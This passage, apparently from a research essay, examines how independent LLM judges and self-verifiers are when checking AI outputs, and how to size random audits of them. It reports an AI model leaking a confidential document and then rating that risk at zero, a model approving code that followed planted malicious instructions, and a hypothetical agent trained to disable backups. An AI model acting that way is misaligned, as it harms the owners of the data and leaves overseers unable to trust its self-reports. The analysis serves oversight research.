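The same caution applies to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). In its main test, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, a question on which people often disagree. Together they were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If they had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%.

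By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. But what these figures mean depends on how often the models are wrong. If overlap is the share of all errors that two judges have in common, independent judges would overlap by about 5% when each is wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% when each is wrong 30% of the time.

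Using a different kind of system doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models made correlated errors, but couldn't determine whether the cause was shared training, literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

Separateness is therefore a matter of degree, and adding a weaker checker can help more than adding a stronger one if its misses overlap less with the self-verifier's. Suppose a self-verifier misses 10% of errors. If an equally good checker is added and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss 6.0% of errors. If the added checker misses 30% of errors but the correlation is only 0.07, both will miss 4.0%. These correlations come from comparing responses, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks, and a weaker checker may also reject more good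 answers.

### From correctness to intent

In mathematics, the generator's mistake and the verifier's failure to catch it are usually both accidents. Checking intent is harder because training may have rewarded the behaviour an overseer should catch. If an agent has learned to switch off backups because doing so earned reward, a self-verifier with the same weights may have learned to approve it. High accuracy on ordinary actions would be weak evidence that the verifier would catch this one, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better.

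There is little direct evidence on how self-verifiers judge safety, but Khullar and colleagues provide some. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 right after leaking it. In another test, rating its own work in context made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. They note that this leniency has effects similar to those of collusion, but probably a different cause.

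The email example also shows that self-verification can help with intent, since the same model identified the danger when it evaluated the action afresh. But the experiment didn't train the model on its own safety ratings. Co-training could weaken this ability if lenient ratings led to more reward.

Separate models may share misjudgments about safety too. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. The models agreed with the reference labels only 71% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Safety labels are often debatable, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

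### A first filter, with audits

One compromise is to have the self-verifier screen every answer and an independent auditor check a random sample of the answers it approves. These audits estimate how many errors the self-verifier misses, unlike audits used during training, which correct the generator.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of approved answers are wrong, it is enough to check 299 random approvals and find no errors. If exactly 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random approvals would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n$ = 299. An auditor who decides beforehand to tolerate one error needs to check 473 approvals, or 628 to tolerate two. For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor needs to check 2,995 approvals even with no errors found.

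A good verifier can still fail such a test. If 0.5% of its approvals are wrong, which is half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 299 audits will find no errors.

The share of approvals that are wrong also differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier approves. Suppose a generator writes 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the verifier approves all the correct ones and nine of the wrong ones. About 1% of its approvals are wrong, but its false acceptance rate is 9%. To show that this rate is at most 1%, the auditor needs 299 known wrong answers, all of which the verifier rejects. The auditor would have to label about 3,000 of this generator's answers to find that many wrong ones.

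The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor is another model, with the 10% miss rate and 0.5 correlation of the earlier example, it catches only 45% of the errors that the verifier let through. Finding no errors in a sample of 299 then shows only that at most 2.2% of approvals are wrong, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 665 audits.

The sample also has to be random, because an auditor who looks only at cases where several checks disagree will miss the errors they share. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. Because training changes the generator's errors, the auditor needs a new sample after each major update.

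Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, no matter how the judge's bias is corrected.

Random audits work best for common mistakes that people can repair afterwards. If an agent takes a disastrous action once in 100,000 actions, a random sample of 299 actions has about a 0.3% chance of including one, and the auditor would see it only after the damage. Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a backup, need an independent check before they happen, however good the self-verifier's record.
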